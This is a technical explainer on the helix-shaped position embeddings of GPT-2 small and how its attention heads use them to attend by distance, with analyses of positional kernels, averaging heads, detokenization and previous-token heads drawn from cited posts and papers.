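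Commenters on Yedidia's post combined these points to explain the helix. A long curve that has to stay near the origin must curl up, and after one full turn it needs another axis to keep the second turn apart from the first. One of them added that even a slight preference for small parameters during training would favour compact shapes, with or without LayerNorm.

Gibson's finding that the norms vary little after about the first 100 positions fits this account, but it isn't strong support because the random walk with a central pull also has steady norms. CodeParrot and the GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles use the same LayerNorm as GPT-2 small, but the similarities between their position embeddings follow different patterns. Limited room may therefore explain why position tables curl, but it doesn't determine the period.

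### Relative distance in text

The last proposed cause is the training text. How words relate in a sentence depends mostly on their relative positions. For example, an adjective usually comes just before its noun, whether the pair is at positions 20 and 21 or 820 and 821. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of regularity can produce waves in learned vectors, although it studies words rather than positions.

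Karkada and colleagues' theory concerns simple word-embedding models, which learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The vectors in these models come from the leading eigenvectors of a normalised table of co-occurrences. For the names of months, each entry depends mainly on the time between the two months, so the table is approximately Toeplitz. Its pattern also wraps around from December to January, so the months form a circle. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of large language models.

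The same calculation explains the PCA artefact, where the eigenvectors come from the analyst's method. Training a word-embedding model, however, stores the leading eigenvectors in the word vectors, so the waves are part of what the model learned.

Extending the theory to GPT-2's positions requires replacing the co-occurrence counts, because every full training window contains every position, so all pairs of positions occur together equally often. The replacement would have to be something like how much the token at position j helps to predict the token after position i. OpenAI probably cut the windows at arbitrary points in a stream of text, in which case this quantity would on average depend only on i − j.

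The simplest version of the theory doesn't predict the waves found in GPT-2. For an open sequence whose statistics fade exponentially with distance, the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives a first component that completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and a second between one and one and a half cycles. It also gives higher-frequency waves smaller amplitudes. GPT-2's dominant pair completes two full cycles. This requires some statistic that doesn't fade steadily, and none of the accounts identifies one with a period of 512 tokens.

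*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) offers a different statistical explanation, based on which words tend to appear at each absolute position. In this theory, the best encoding places two positions far apart if their word frequencies differ greatly, and sinusoids are approximately optimal when those frequencies change smoothly along the input. Cirrincione tested the theory on an artificial corpus and on BERT with two collections of reviews, where each input starts at the beginning of a text. The theory fits GPT-2 less well, because in windows cut at arbitrary points, the word frequencies at positions 300 and 700 are almost identical. The theory gives no reason to separate these positions, but GPT-2 does, which suggests that relations between positions matter more than the words typical of each.

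Other models provide some evidence that training favours dependence on relative distance. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured how closely the dot products of learned position embeddings resemble a Toeplitz matrix, in which each entry depends only on the distance between two positions. The second release of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained for longer than the first and came closer to a Toeplitz matrix. Among the models they compared, those with a closer match also performed better. When they replaced every word vector with the average one, the attention scores in ALBERT's first layer had the same structure. These results don't show that training favours the circular part of the helix, because a Toeplitz matrix does not have to oscillate.

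*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers* also examines a small transformer trained to add numbers written as digits, a task that lacks this symmetry because a digit's meaning depends on its place in the number. The similarities between the model's averaged position vectors had many abrupt jumps, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about 50% of the pattern, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2. The model also differs from GPT-2 in size and vocabulary, so the task may not fully explain the difference.

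Luo and Love also examined models of GPT-2 small's size that had learned the neuroscience articles in reverse or with the tokens permuted. They describe a weak decline in similarity across these models and the one trained in normal order. Reversing a text preserves the distances between words, but permuting it separates neighbours. If the permuted model has a similar decline, ordinary phrases cannot be its only source.

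### Variation that a cause must explain

A complete explanation must also account for models whose learned position tables have no clear periodicity. Luo and Love compare several model families, and the two-layer model adds a very simple case.

| Model | Training text | How similarity changes with distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | web pages | oscillates smoothly |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | general text | lacks GPT-2's periodic pattern |
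| OPT, 350 million | general text | oscillates much like GPT-2 |
| OPT, 1.3 to 6.7 billion | general text | lacks GPT-2's periodic pattern |
| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion | academic papers | oscillates |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | academic papers | closer to a simple decline |
| CodeParrot, 110 million | Python code | oscillates, in a different pattern from GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | Python code | differs from the small CodeParrot and from GPT-2 XL |
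| Two-layer model without MLP blocks | – | falls, then oscillates |

Training text cannot be the only cause of the periodicity, because only some sizes of OPT show it. Architecture cannot be the only cause either, because CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but not its periodicity. Size alone has no consistent effect, since the larger Galactica models lack the pattern, while in OPT only the 350-million-parameter model, near the small end of the range, has it. That model complicates explanations based on LayerNorm. Its similarities look more like GPT-2's than those of any other OPT model, yet in Hugging Face's implementation it applies LayerNorm after each block, while GPT-2 and the other OPT sizes apply it before.

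Chance differences between training runs might explain some of this variation, but the five Stanford models differ from OpenAI's in the same ways, which is hard to attribute to chance. Luo and Love doubt that the oscillations reflect a hierarchy in the text, such as sentences within paragraphs, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They suggest that periodicity may help to distinguish distant positions, but consider that it could also be an artefact of training.

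The two-layer model has a helix, so a helix requires neither many layers nor MLP blocks. That rules out a commenter's guess that the helix comes from the non-linear function in GPT-2's MLP blocks. The model's position embeddings are longest at the start of the context, then shorten to a roughly constant length. One possible reason, raised in the post, is that early positions receive more training. They do in one respect, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. The embedding at position 10 can influence nearly every prediction in a window, while the one at position 1,000 can influence only the last few. No published experiment shows that this causes the difference in length.

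A commenter on Yedidia's post reported that three dimensions capture almost all of GPT-2's position table, while Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M use all their dimensions. But those two models have no learned position table. They use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by fixed angles inside every attention block. The matrices the commenter plotted for them must have held something else, most likely token vectors, so they are not examples of a learned position table without a helix.

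## How the helix makes heads attend by distance

The attention heads of GPT-2 small use both parts of the helix to favour nearby tokens. The component along the axis makes the attention score rise steadily with position, and the circular component makes that rise steeper close to the current token. This is easiest to see in layer 0, where the effects of token and position can still be separated almost exactly.

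### A slope from the query bias

The simplest positional term in the attention score is the query bias multiplied by the position part of the key, b_Q·(p′_j W_K). It is linear in p_j apart from LayerNorm's divisor, so up to that divisor it equals κ·p_j, where κ is a vector of 768 numbers fixed by the head's weights. Inserting the idealised helix gives

κ·p_j = κ·c + a(κ·u)j + r(κ·v cos ωj + κ·w sin ωj)

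Softmax cancels the constant κ·c. If κ lies mostly along the axis u and is nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle, the waves are small and the term is nearly linear in j. In most of layer 0's 12 heads, the term rises almost linearly with j. The clear exception is head 0.5, where it favours the start of the context.

The causal mask hides everything after the current position i, so the highest visible point of a rising line is always at i. Let b be the slope after division by √64, and d = i − j the distance from query to key. The score is then bj = bi − bd. The term bi cancels too, and the weights are

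a_ij = exp(−bd) / (1 + exp(−b) + … + exp(−bi)) ≈ (1 − exp(−b)) exp(−bd)

The approximation holds once i is several times larger than 1/b. The weights then depend only on distance, even though the score depends only on absolute position. The nearest 1/b tokens get about 63% of the attention and the nearest 3/b get about 95%, so 1/b is a convenient measure of the head's window.

The query bias suits this purpose because it is the same for every query, whereas a slope that came from the query's token would change from word to word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compares the slope, which GPT-2 learned in training, to ALiBi, a scheme in which engineers build a penalty proportional to distance into the attention scores.

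In head 0.0, the term rises by more than 20 between positions 150 and 500. This figure is almost certainly from before the division by √64. Dividing 20/350 by 8 gives a slope of about 0.007 per position and a window of about 140 tokens. If the figure were from after the division, the slope would be 0.057 and the window about 17 tokens. Kamoda and colleagues plot the same term, which they define before the division, and their axis for head 0.0 is marked from −25 to 25 over the full context. A rise of 20 over 350 positions would come to about 58 over 1,024, which fits their plot.

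The rise is more than 20, so the window is somewhat narrower than 140 tokens. But head 0.0's attention decays over only about 50 tokens, and most of the difference comes from the circle.

### What the circle adds

The position–position term, (p′_i W_Q)·(p′_j W_K), compares the query's place with the key's. For the circular part of the helix, a head's weights reduce to a 2-by-2 matrix between the sines and cosines of the two positions. Any such product has the form

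A cos(ω(j − i) − φ) + B cos(ω(i + j) − ψ)

where A, B, φ and ψ depend on the head. The wave of size A depends only on the distance between the positions, and the wave of size B on their sum. A head that treats "two places back" the same way throughout the context needs a small B, which means that its matrix does little more than rotate and scale the circle.

The wave of size A peaks at j = i + φ/ω. If φ were zero, the peak would be at the current token, and the closest 20 or 30 tokens would get nearly equal scores because a wave is flat at its peak. If φ is between zero and half a cycle, the peak is ahead of the query, where the mask hides it, and the visible part of the wave rises towards the current token.

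Head 0.0 appears to work this way. For a query at position 500, the head's position–position term is about 3 higher for keys around position 150 than for the last few tokens before the query. With a period of 512, a peak near 150 implies another near 662, well after the query.

By itself, this term would make the head attend more to tokens 350 places back than to the ones beside it. The slope from the query bias prevents that because its rise of 20 outweighs the difference of 3, leaving 17, or 2.1 after the division. The nearest tokens therefore get at least about eight times the weight of those around position 150. This ratio is smaller than the undivided scores suggest, but it keeps the head from attending equally to tokens one turn of the helix away.

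The axes of Kamoda and colleagues' plots allow a rough estimate of how much the wave and the bias term each contribute. For a query at position 500, head 0.0's wave has an amplitude of 5 to 15. At its steepest, the wave rises by 0.06 to 0.18 per position, or 0.008 to 0.023 after the division. Adding the bias slope of 0.007 gives a window of 33 to 67 tokens. In head 0.7, the bias term rises by roughly 200 over the whole context, which alone would give a window of about 40 tokens. The wave has an amplitude of at least 125, and its steepest part would narrow the window to 5 tokens or fewer.

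The attention weights from both terms together agree with these estimates. They peak at roughly 0.02 in head 0.0 and 0.2 in head 0.7. A decaying exponential peaks at 1 − exp(−b), so these values correspond to windows of about 50 tokens and 4 to 5 tokens. The bias slope dominates over hundreds of positions, while the circle largely determines how sharply attention is concentrated on the last few.

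The query's token has less influence. Most tokens barely change which positions the heads favour, and those with a larger effect mainly raise or lower the whole slope. Even the two most extreme tokens in head 0.0 don't change the overall shape.

### Positional kernels

A positional kernel combines all of a head's positional terms in one pattern, which makes heads easier to compare. Split the key at position j into a part P_j that depends only on the position and a remainder E_j that depends on content. For a query q_i, the kernel is the softmax of the positional scores alone:

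kernel_i(j) = exp(q_i·P_j/8) / (exp(q_i·P_0/8) + … + exp(q_i·P_i/8))

In layer 0, this is the attention pattern that the head would produce if every position held the same token. With c_j = exp(q_i·E_j/8) as the content factor, the actual attention weight is

a_ij = kernel_i(j)·c_j / (kernel_i(0)·c_0 + … + kernel_i(i)·c_i)

The denominator is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. A token whose content factor is above that average gets more attention than its position alone would give it, and one below it gets less.

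The kernels of layer 0 fall into three types.

| Kernel | Heads | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|
| local | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | about the last 5 tokens |
| slowly decaying | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 | tens of tokens, about 50 in most of these heads |
| nearly uniform | 0.5, 0.11 | the whole visible context |

In principle, a head has a different kernel for every query, but heads 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, one of each type, keep much the same kernel for queries at successive positions in a chapter of the Bible. In head 0.7, the kernel simply moves with the query. One chapter is a narrow sample, but the result agrees with the small effect that query tokens have on the slope. It is therefore reasonable to treat each head as having a single kernel.

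The effective token count expresses a kernel's spread as a single number:

ETC = 1 / (kernel_i(0)² + kernel_i(1)² + … + kernel_i(i)²)

If the kernel is uniform over m tokens, each squared weight is 1/m² and the count is m. For an exponential kernel with slope b, the sum of squares is (1 − exp(−b))/(1 + exp(−b)), or about b/2, so the count is about 2/b. A window of 1/b = 50 tokens therefore has an effective token count of about 100, because the exponential's tail extends well beyond 1/b. In later layers, the calculation leaves out the first five or so positions, which often receive attention for reasons unrelated to distance.

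The same three types appear throughout GPT-2 small when the count is computed for all 144 heads at position 512, though their proportions vary by layer. Layer 1 has mostly broad kernels, and many of its heads seem to ignore content altogether. Local kernels are especially common in layers 2 and 3. Heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5, which continue repeated sequences, have nearly uniform kernels, as expected, since their target can be at any distance. GPT-2 medium has a similar arrangement.

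*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also finds positional heads just after layer 0, but by examining what heads write to the residual stream rather than where they attend. It fits the variation in a head's output between occurrences of the same token with smooth functions of the query's position: a line, a parabola and four pairs of waves. The paper identifies heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7 as a positional cluster. It measures the share of variance that position explains, which is a stricter test than decoding position from the output, because position can be easy to decode from a component that accounts for very little of that output.

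Attention windows of several sizes also develop in models trained without natural language. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained GPT models on text generated from artificial grammars and found that attention depended strongly on distance, at different scales in different heads and layers. To isolate the attention that distance didn't explain, it subtracted each head's average attention at a given distance from the individual weights at that distance. The remaining attention was strongest on tokens that end a grammatical unit and dropped rapidly on the tokens around them. This method subtracts the effect of distance, whereas a positional kernel divides it out, so the two can attribute different parts of the same attention pattern to distance.

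### Averaging the last 50 tokens

Heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 have nearly the same kernel, with a window of about 50 tokens, and depend only weakly on content. Head 0.10 also attends more to earlier copies of the current token, but spreads its attention fairly evenly when there are none. These six are called contextual heads, and each computes something close to a weighted average of the recent text.

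Averaging makes these heads easier to analyse. Normally the softmax denominator is an obstacle, because it depends on every visible token. If the content factors of the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of their weighted average would be

Var(c) × (kernel_i(0)² + … + kernel_i(i)²) = Var(c)/ETC

With an effective token count of 100, the denominator's standard deviation is a tenth of the content factor's, so we can treat the denominator as a constant for a given query.

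Tokens in real text are not independent, so the denominator still varies between kinds of text. Head 0.6 gives extra weight to keywords and head 0.8 to common function words, which makes their denominators sensitive to the proportion of keywords. The Bible, which has many line breaks because of its verses, has below-average denominators in head 0.6 and above-average ones in head 0.8. In ordinary prose, a fixed denominator should cause errors of at most about 25% in these two heads, and smaller errors in the other four.

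If we fix the denominators and use the common word " the" as the query, the combined output of the six heads is approximately

kernel(0)·o(x_0) + kernel(1)·o(x_1) + … + kernel(i)·o(x_i)

Here o(x_j) is a vector that adds up what the six heads would each write for the token at position j, and it depends only on that token. The sum over positions is a bag of tokens weighted by recency. It records which tokens occurred recently but almost nothing about their order. With a window of 50, moving a token by one place changes its weight by only 2%.

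Most heads in layer 0 that attend more than about 7 tokens back either compute such an average or respond almost entirely to copies of the current token. The layer's MLP block can therefore detect the topic, language or style of the wider text only from which tokens occur, not from how they are arranged.

Attention in the contextual heads is mostly positional, but their output depends heavily on content. The kernel determines how much weight each position gets, and the token at that position determines what is added. Each of the MLP block's 3,072 neurons takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector, so every recent token pushes a neuron towards or away from activating by a predictable amount. In about 100 neurons, at least one token contributes more than 5, the threshold used to select them. Most of these neurons respond to a particular topic, language or sentiment, such as astronomy,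 cooking or Spanish text.

Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise its activation, while "color", "defense" and "Texas" lower it. A single spelling is weak evidence, but the contributions of several dozen tokens add up, much as a naive Bayes classifier combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The texts that activate the neuron most are price lists full of pound signs, so an automated labelling method described it as a neuron for currency. The weights show its function more clearly because they also include the American spellings that count against it.

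In neuron 1121, tokens with an opening bracket contribute about 1 and tokens with a closing bracket about −1, so its input is roughly a fading count of unclosed brackets.

In a test on a neuron that responds to religious text, the bag-of-tokens approximation follows the general course of the activation and mostly matches when the neuron is active, but is off by about 0.5 at individual tokens. The approximation also works less well at the start of a prompt that begins with endoftext, because that token has a large content factor and takes attention away from the actual text for roughly the first 50 positions.

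### Joining the pieces of a word

The local heads have a different use in detokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words, such as " sapiens", which becomes " sap" and "iens". In detokenization, a model's early layers combine these pieces into a representation of the whole word or name. For this, a head needs to attend to tokens that are nearby and belong with the current one. Kamoda and colleagues studied these two conditions separately, using GPT-2 small's weights without running the model. They expanded layer 0's attention scores into the six terms that softmax does not cancel, and kept LayerNorm's divisor in each.

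One test of which tokens belong together uses the content–content term to rank all 50,257 tokens as possible keys for a given query. For "iens", the two highest-ranked tokens in head 0.7 are " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it. For " Jackson", the same head ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" near the top.

They then tested how well each head ranks the tokens that often come directly before the query token in OpenWebText. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Head 0.7 has the highest average score over all query tokens (0.88), followed by heads 0.11 (0.81), 0.6 (0.79), 0.0 (0.73), 0.4 (0.69) and 0.3 (0.63). Heads 0.1 and 0.5 score only 0.40 and 0.29 because both favour copies of the query token, which rarely come directly before it.

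This ranking does not match the division by kernels. Heads 0.11, 0.6 and 0.0 score higher than heads 0.3 and 0.4, but their kernels are too broad to single out an adjacent token. Tokens that often appear next to each other also tend to occur in texts on the same subject, so a head that attends to related words over a long stretch of text can also score well. Head 0.7 is the best candidate for joining word pieces because it has both the highest score and a local kernel. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 also find many of the right partners, such as "Tok" for "yo".

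If the kernel falls off with slope b, a token whose content gives it a score advantage of x can be x/b places further back than another token and get the same weight. An advantage of 2 makes up for 100 places in a head with a window of 50 tokens, but only 10 places in a head with a window of 5. A local head therefore gives little weight to even a good match a sentence or two back.

Kamoda and colleagues compared the positional terms with the model's attention on OpenWebText, with the query at position 500. The two are similar in head 0.7. Head 0.1 attends mostly to the current token, which its slowly decaying kernel does not predict. In head 0.1, the content–content scores range from −47 to 127, while the position–position term varies only from about −40 to 0, so a matching token easily overrides the effect of distance. A kernel describes actual attention well only if the content factors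 don't vary much more than the kernel does.

They also removed the terms one at a time and measured how much the attention distribution changed. Removing the content–content term, the position–position term or either query-bias term had a large effect, while removing either of the two mixed terms had a smaller one. This is further evidence that the kernel depends little on the query's token. The query bias also affects which tokens a head favours. In head 0.7 it raises the scores of rare tokens, and its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, compared with −0.31 in head 0.1.

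In ten of the heads, the mixed term between query position and key content makes early queries favour common tokens and late queries favour rare ones, with almost no effect in the middle of the context. The linear part of the helix could produce this change of sign, but it does not explain why early queries favour common tokens rather than rare ones.

The local heads' preference for preceding tokens also applies to single-token words, which have no other pieces to join during detokenization. The weights don't explain where or how GPT-2 turns off the joining for these words, and Kamoda and colleagues leave the question open.

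### Where the split becomes approximate

LayerNorm's divisor depends on the token, so no exact decomposition has purely positional terms. The terms that Kamoda and colleagues use add up exactly, but the positional ones still vary with the token. Using an average divisor removes that dependence but makes the sum slightly wrong.

In one example that uses average divisors, the query is " century" at position 90, and " 19" is at position 88. The approximate scores are consistently 0.5 to 1 below the true ones. Both tokens have less variance than average, so their true divisors are smaller and their position parts are larger than the approximation assumes.

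Softmax cancels the part of this error that all keys share, so the error can change the weights only through its spread across keys, which is at most 0.5. If these scores were measured before the division by 8, as the slope in head 0.0 appears to have been, the division shrinks the spread to about 0.06, and the relative weight of two keys changes by at most about 6%.

The error can be larger away from the middle of the context, because a wrong divisor changes a positional score in proportion to the score's size. With " the" as the query, the contextual heads' positional scores at nearby keys, after the division, are about 0 around position 500 but reach about 5 around position 1,000. The true divisor differs from its average by up to about 15%, which barely affects a score near 0 but can change a score of 5 by about 0.75, enough to double or halve the attention weight. Such errors largely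 average out in contextual heads, which attend to many tokens, but a local head attends to too few for that.

In later layers, the position part of each key has to be estimated. The usual method runs GPT-2 on about 500 texts and averages each head's keys at every position. This gives the correct kernel only if the average content is the same at all positions. That assumption fails if the model represents something like the number of the current sentence, which grows with position but depends on the text. It also fails for heads that attend to endoftext when they have nothing else to contribute. Kernels in these layers are therefore useful heuristics rather than exact parts of the computation. The slope from the query bias does not extend to these layers either. In layers 3 to 10, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the query bias aligns with the key at position 0 and tends to point away from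 the keys at all other positions.

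## How later layers find the previous token

The local heads in layer 0 spread their attention over about the last five tokens. Some later heads are far more selective. Head 4.11, for example, gives nearly all of its attention to the previous token in almost any text. Heads that mainly do this are called previous-token heads, and they let the model copy information from each token to the next. Such a head would work poorly if it found the current position on the helix and attended to the position one step back, because neighbouring positions are so close together.

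### One step on the helix

One step along the helix turns the circle by only 0.70 degrees. Suppose a head's query points straight at the circular part of the target's position embedding. Leaving aside the axis of the helix, the score of a key d steps from the target is r² cos ωd. This is highest at the target, and one step away it is lower by only

r²(1 − cos ω) ≈ 0.00008 r²

Suppose instead that the query points along the tangent, the direction in which the circle runs at the target. The score is then r² sin ωd, which changes over one step by

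r² sin ω ≈ 0.012 r²

or about 160 times as much. This score keeps rising for 128 positions beyond the target, so the method relies on the causal mask to hide later positions.

In head 0.7, for example, the wave has an amplitude of at least 125. If it were exactly 125, a query pointing at the target would give each neighbour 99.9% of the target's weight, while a query pointing along the tangent would lower the weight by 17% with each step back. The tangent query is also less sensitive to noise from token vectors and the outputs of earlier heads, which have components along the position directions. With a query pointing at the target, an error of 0.1 in the divided score could make a position nine steps away outrank the target, but with the tangent query the same error could not reverse the order of two neighbours.

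*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes that GPT-2 measures the distance between two copies of a token in a similarly local way. In its toy version, two attention heads write the difference between two points on a curve. Pairs of MLP neurons, each covering one stretch of the curve, then measure that difference, and noise common to both neurons in a pair cancels. The toy version shows that this design would work, but not that GPT-2's weights implement it.

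### Blurring the position table

Yedidia's experiments of August 2023 contradict his first post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, which described the position table as the model's only way to identify where a token is. He divided GPT-2 small's position embeddings into groups of neighbours and replaced each embedding with its group's average. With groups of ten, this gives nine out of ten pairs of neighbouring positions identical embeddings. But the model's output barely changed with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance began to break down only at around 50 or 100.

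One of his prompts contains about a dozen examples of a reply that repeats a quoted string, then asks for " apple orange". GPT-2 small gave " apple" or a variant more than 99% probability as the next word. When he reversed the two words in the request, " orange" got more than 99%. Both results held after the averaging, even though the averaged table could not reliably indicate which word came first. The averaging also left the attention patterns of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 nearly unchanged on a passage from OpenWebText.

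Yedidia then left the table intact and, at every fifth position, set the attention weight on the preceding position to zero throughout layers 0 to 3. This disrupted head 4.11's pattern, so the head depends on something that earlier layers pass from one token to the next. The experiment does not identify what that is, because it blocks information about both the previous token's content and its position.

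These results come from a forum post that shows a few prompts and attention plots but does not report the loss over a large sample of text, so a modest decline in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. When a commenter asked for plots of all 144 heads, Yedidia posted them and said that, from a quick look, averaging made little difference to most heads but mattered for heads 0.4 and 0.7.

Those exceptions are to be expected because both heads have local kernels, a type that *positional kernels of attention heads* illustrates with head 0.7. A kernel five tokens wide cannot keep its shape when ten positions share one embedding, though a kernel 50 tokens wide hardly changes. Heads in layer 0 also have no earlier layer from which to recover the lost detail. The table therefore does contain fine position information, and at least two heads use it.

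### Order from the causal mask

The mask is the other source of order, because each position can attend to one more token than the position before it. If a head attends evenly to every token available, its outputs at two neighbouring positions are averages that share all but one term. If the values are unrelated vectors of equal length, an average over the first n tokens and one over the first m, where m is larger, have a cosine similarity of √(n/m). For neighbours around position 500, this is 0.999. That drop of 0.001 is about 13 times the drop for one step on the circle.

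Heads that favour recent tokens produce a much larger drop. If a head's kernel is exponential with slope b, the same assumptions give a similarity of exp(−bd) between outputs d positions apart. A window of 50 tokens, typical of the contextual heads in layer 0, gives a drop of 2% per step, and a window of five gives 18%. The actual drops are smaller because real values resemble one another. The calculation still suggests why a blurred table can be enough, since it only has to separate tokens tens of places apart for a head to favour recent ones. The mask then makes the head's output differ between neighbours.

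*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) found this effect in models that have no position embeddings. The paper measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has a vector more similar to the current token's vector. Chance gives a score of about 0.5. Averaged over four tasks with strings of digits, the score was about 0.5 for the token vectors. After the first layer, it was 0.98 in untrained models and 0.89 in trained ones. In a model without a causal mask, it stayed near 0.5 in every layer.

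The main models had 10.6 million parameters and read at most about 22 characters. The signal is also imprecise. A separate network could use these similarities to estimate a token's position in a 32-token input to within about four places. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the pattern probably cannot fully explain their models' perfect scores on tasks that depend on position.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) disputes that the causal mask works as a position encoding. Its experiments used training sequences in which the useful item was at either the beginning or the end. Models with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the beginning but not the end. GPT-2's position table supplies the preference for recent tokens that those models did not learn, so the mask could still add the finer detail in GPT-2.

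### A second helix in the residual stream

Attention's output changes the position-dependent part of the residual stream, and Yedidia calls the result the extended positional embedding. To measure it, he gave GPT-2 small a prompt of one token, such as " hello", repeated 1,024 times. Since every token is the same, any difference between positions in the residual stream must come from position. Subtracting the average over all positions removes the constant contribution of " hello".

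The choice of token makes little difference, and averaging over 100 such prompts gives almost the same vectors. Before layer 0, the procedure returns the original position table with its average removed.

At layer 2 the extended embeddings also form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the first. The angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, a direction in one space keeps 97% of its squared length when projected onto the other. But the two helices follow different paths within that space, so a method that reads position from the original table could give wrong positions in the middle layers. The extended embeddings also have about a third as many coordinates far from zero, which Yedidia could not explain.

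When he averaged the extended embeddings in groups of ten just before head 2.2, the head's attention pattern degraded badly. Averaging the original table in the same way had done little harm. Head 2.2 therefore needs fine position information, but it gets this from the residual stream, after earlier layers have restored the detail that averaging removed from the table.

### A rising score and a penalty for matches

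Near the current token, head 2.2's scores rise with key position, like the linear term that Kamoda and colleagues found in layer 0. Yedidia attributes the rise to a query that points along the tangent to the extended helix. Because the mask hides later tokens, this rise alone would give the current token the highest score. But the head also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest.

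The penalty requires no information about position. The content–content term is e M fᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ and e and f are the token parts of the query's and key's residual vectors. If M multiplies token vectors by roughly −γ, the term is about −γ e·f, which is strongly negative when the two tokens are the same and close to zero when they are unrelated. If the sign is positive instead, the head attends more to copies of the current token, as heads 0.1 and 0.5 do.

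Heads 2.2 and 3.3 give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. A slope of 1.1 per position and a penalty of 5, both after the division by 8, would produce that ratio:

| Case | Current token | Previous token | Two places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| slope only | 67% | 22% | 7% |
| slope and penalty | 1% | 66% | 22% |
| slope and penalty, previous token identical to current | 4% | 1% | 63% |

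The last row shows why these heads work poorly when a token repeats. The penalty applies to both copies, so most of the attention moves to the token before them. Replacing the previous token with a copy of the current one therefore shows that heads 2.2 and 3.3 rely partly on content. They look positional in ordinary text because swapping one unrelated word for another leaves their attention one place back.

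The mechanism also implies that these heads behave differently in the repeated " hello" prompts. In those prompts, every visible token matches the current one, so all receive the same penalty. An equal penalty doesn't change the softmax output, so the current token should get the most attention. Extended embeddings measured after layer 2 may therefore differ from those in ordinary text.

The slope may not come from the helix alone. A slope of 1.1 is about five times the slope in head 0.7, where the previous token gets only slightly less weight than the current one. Head 2.2 could amplify the helix much more strongly than head 0.7 does, or use finer differences that earlier heads added to the residual stream. Yedidia's diagram of the tangent is consistent with the rising scores, but he did not report how much of the rise the tangent accounts for.

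*Sparse attention 4* describes a toy previous-token head that also relies on similar vectors receiving less attention. Its position embeddings have only two numbers each. During training, the previous token's position embedding moved in the opposite direction from those of the current token and the two tokens further back. Position embeddings on the same side as the current token's receive less attention, so the previous token gets the most. This head penalizes similar position embeddings, whereas head 2.2 penalizes similar tokens.

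### How head 4.11 sharpens the pattern

To rank previous-token heads, Yedidia averaged each head's attention at each token distance. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, distance 1 had the highest average. He then divided the second-highest average by the highest, so a lower ratio means a more selective head. Head 4.11 scored 0.01, head 5.6 scored 0.18, and heads 2.2 and 3.3 both scored 0.33. The next seven heads scored between 0.43 and 0.52. Attention to position 0 has little effect on the ratio because that position is at a different distance from every query, so a head can rank high even if it often attends there.

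Head 4.11's scores also differ before the mask is applied, with a sharp peak one place back instead of a low score at the current token. Comparing the current token with itself cannot produce such a peak, so Yedidia infers that the head reads information left by earlier layers. He describes it as combining signals from heads 1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7, all of which have the low score at the current token.

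A second softmax could turn the early heads' modest preference for the previous token into a strong one. The early heads give 66% of their attention to the previous token and 22% to the one before it. If head 4.11's scores were about 10.5 times these weights, they would differ by 4.6, and the head would attend to the previous token about 100 times as much as to the one before it.

Blurring the extended embeddings impaired head 2.2, but blurring them just before head 4.11 did that head little harm. Together with the blocking experiment, this is good evidence that head 4.11 relies on earlier heads. It does not show that head 4.11 relies mainly on those six heads, which would require disabling them separately. Head 4.11 also has trouble when two consecutive tokens are identical, as one would expect if it inherits the earlier heads' errors.

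*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* used sparse autoencoders to examine the queries and keys of head 4.11. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. In head 4.11, most features responded to a range of 10 to 20 positions, although positions 0 and 1 always had clear features of their own. Together the features reproduced the previous-token pattern well, but they were only weakly related to the original position embeddings. Head 2.2 gave similar results.

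This is consistent with a head that does not read position directly from the table. However, the project lasted two weeks, and neither changing the number of features nor training for longer produced sharper ones. It remained unclear whether sharper features exist.

Later layers use head 4.11's output when they copy text. An induction head, such as 5.5, attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token. Yedidia tested this connection by prompting GPT-2 small to repeat " ninja turtle pirate". After " ninja" in the reply, the model normally gives " turtle" 99% probability. He changed head 4.11's attention so that " pirate", rather than " turtle", received the information that " ninja" came before it, and he doubled the head's output. The probability of " pirate" rose to 65%, and that of " turtle" fell to 26%. Without the doubling, the change had little effect, possibly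 because later layers also read the output of the earlier previous-token heads directly.

### A head that needs only position

Head 0.3 of the two-layer model without MLP blocks finds the previous token more directly. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* ran that model on random tokens with both the token vectors and the position embeddings, then with each alone. With only the position embeddings, the attention score from position 8 is highest for position 7. Positions 6 and 8 come next with nearly equal scores, and the rest are far lower. After softmax, position 7 gets essentially all the attention.

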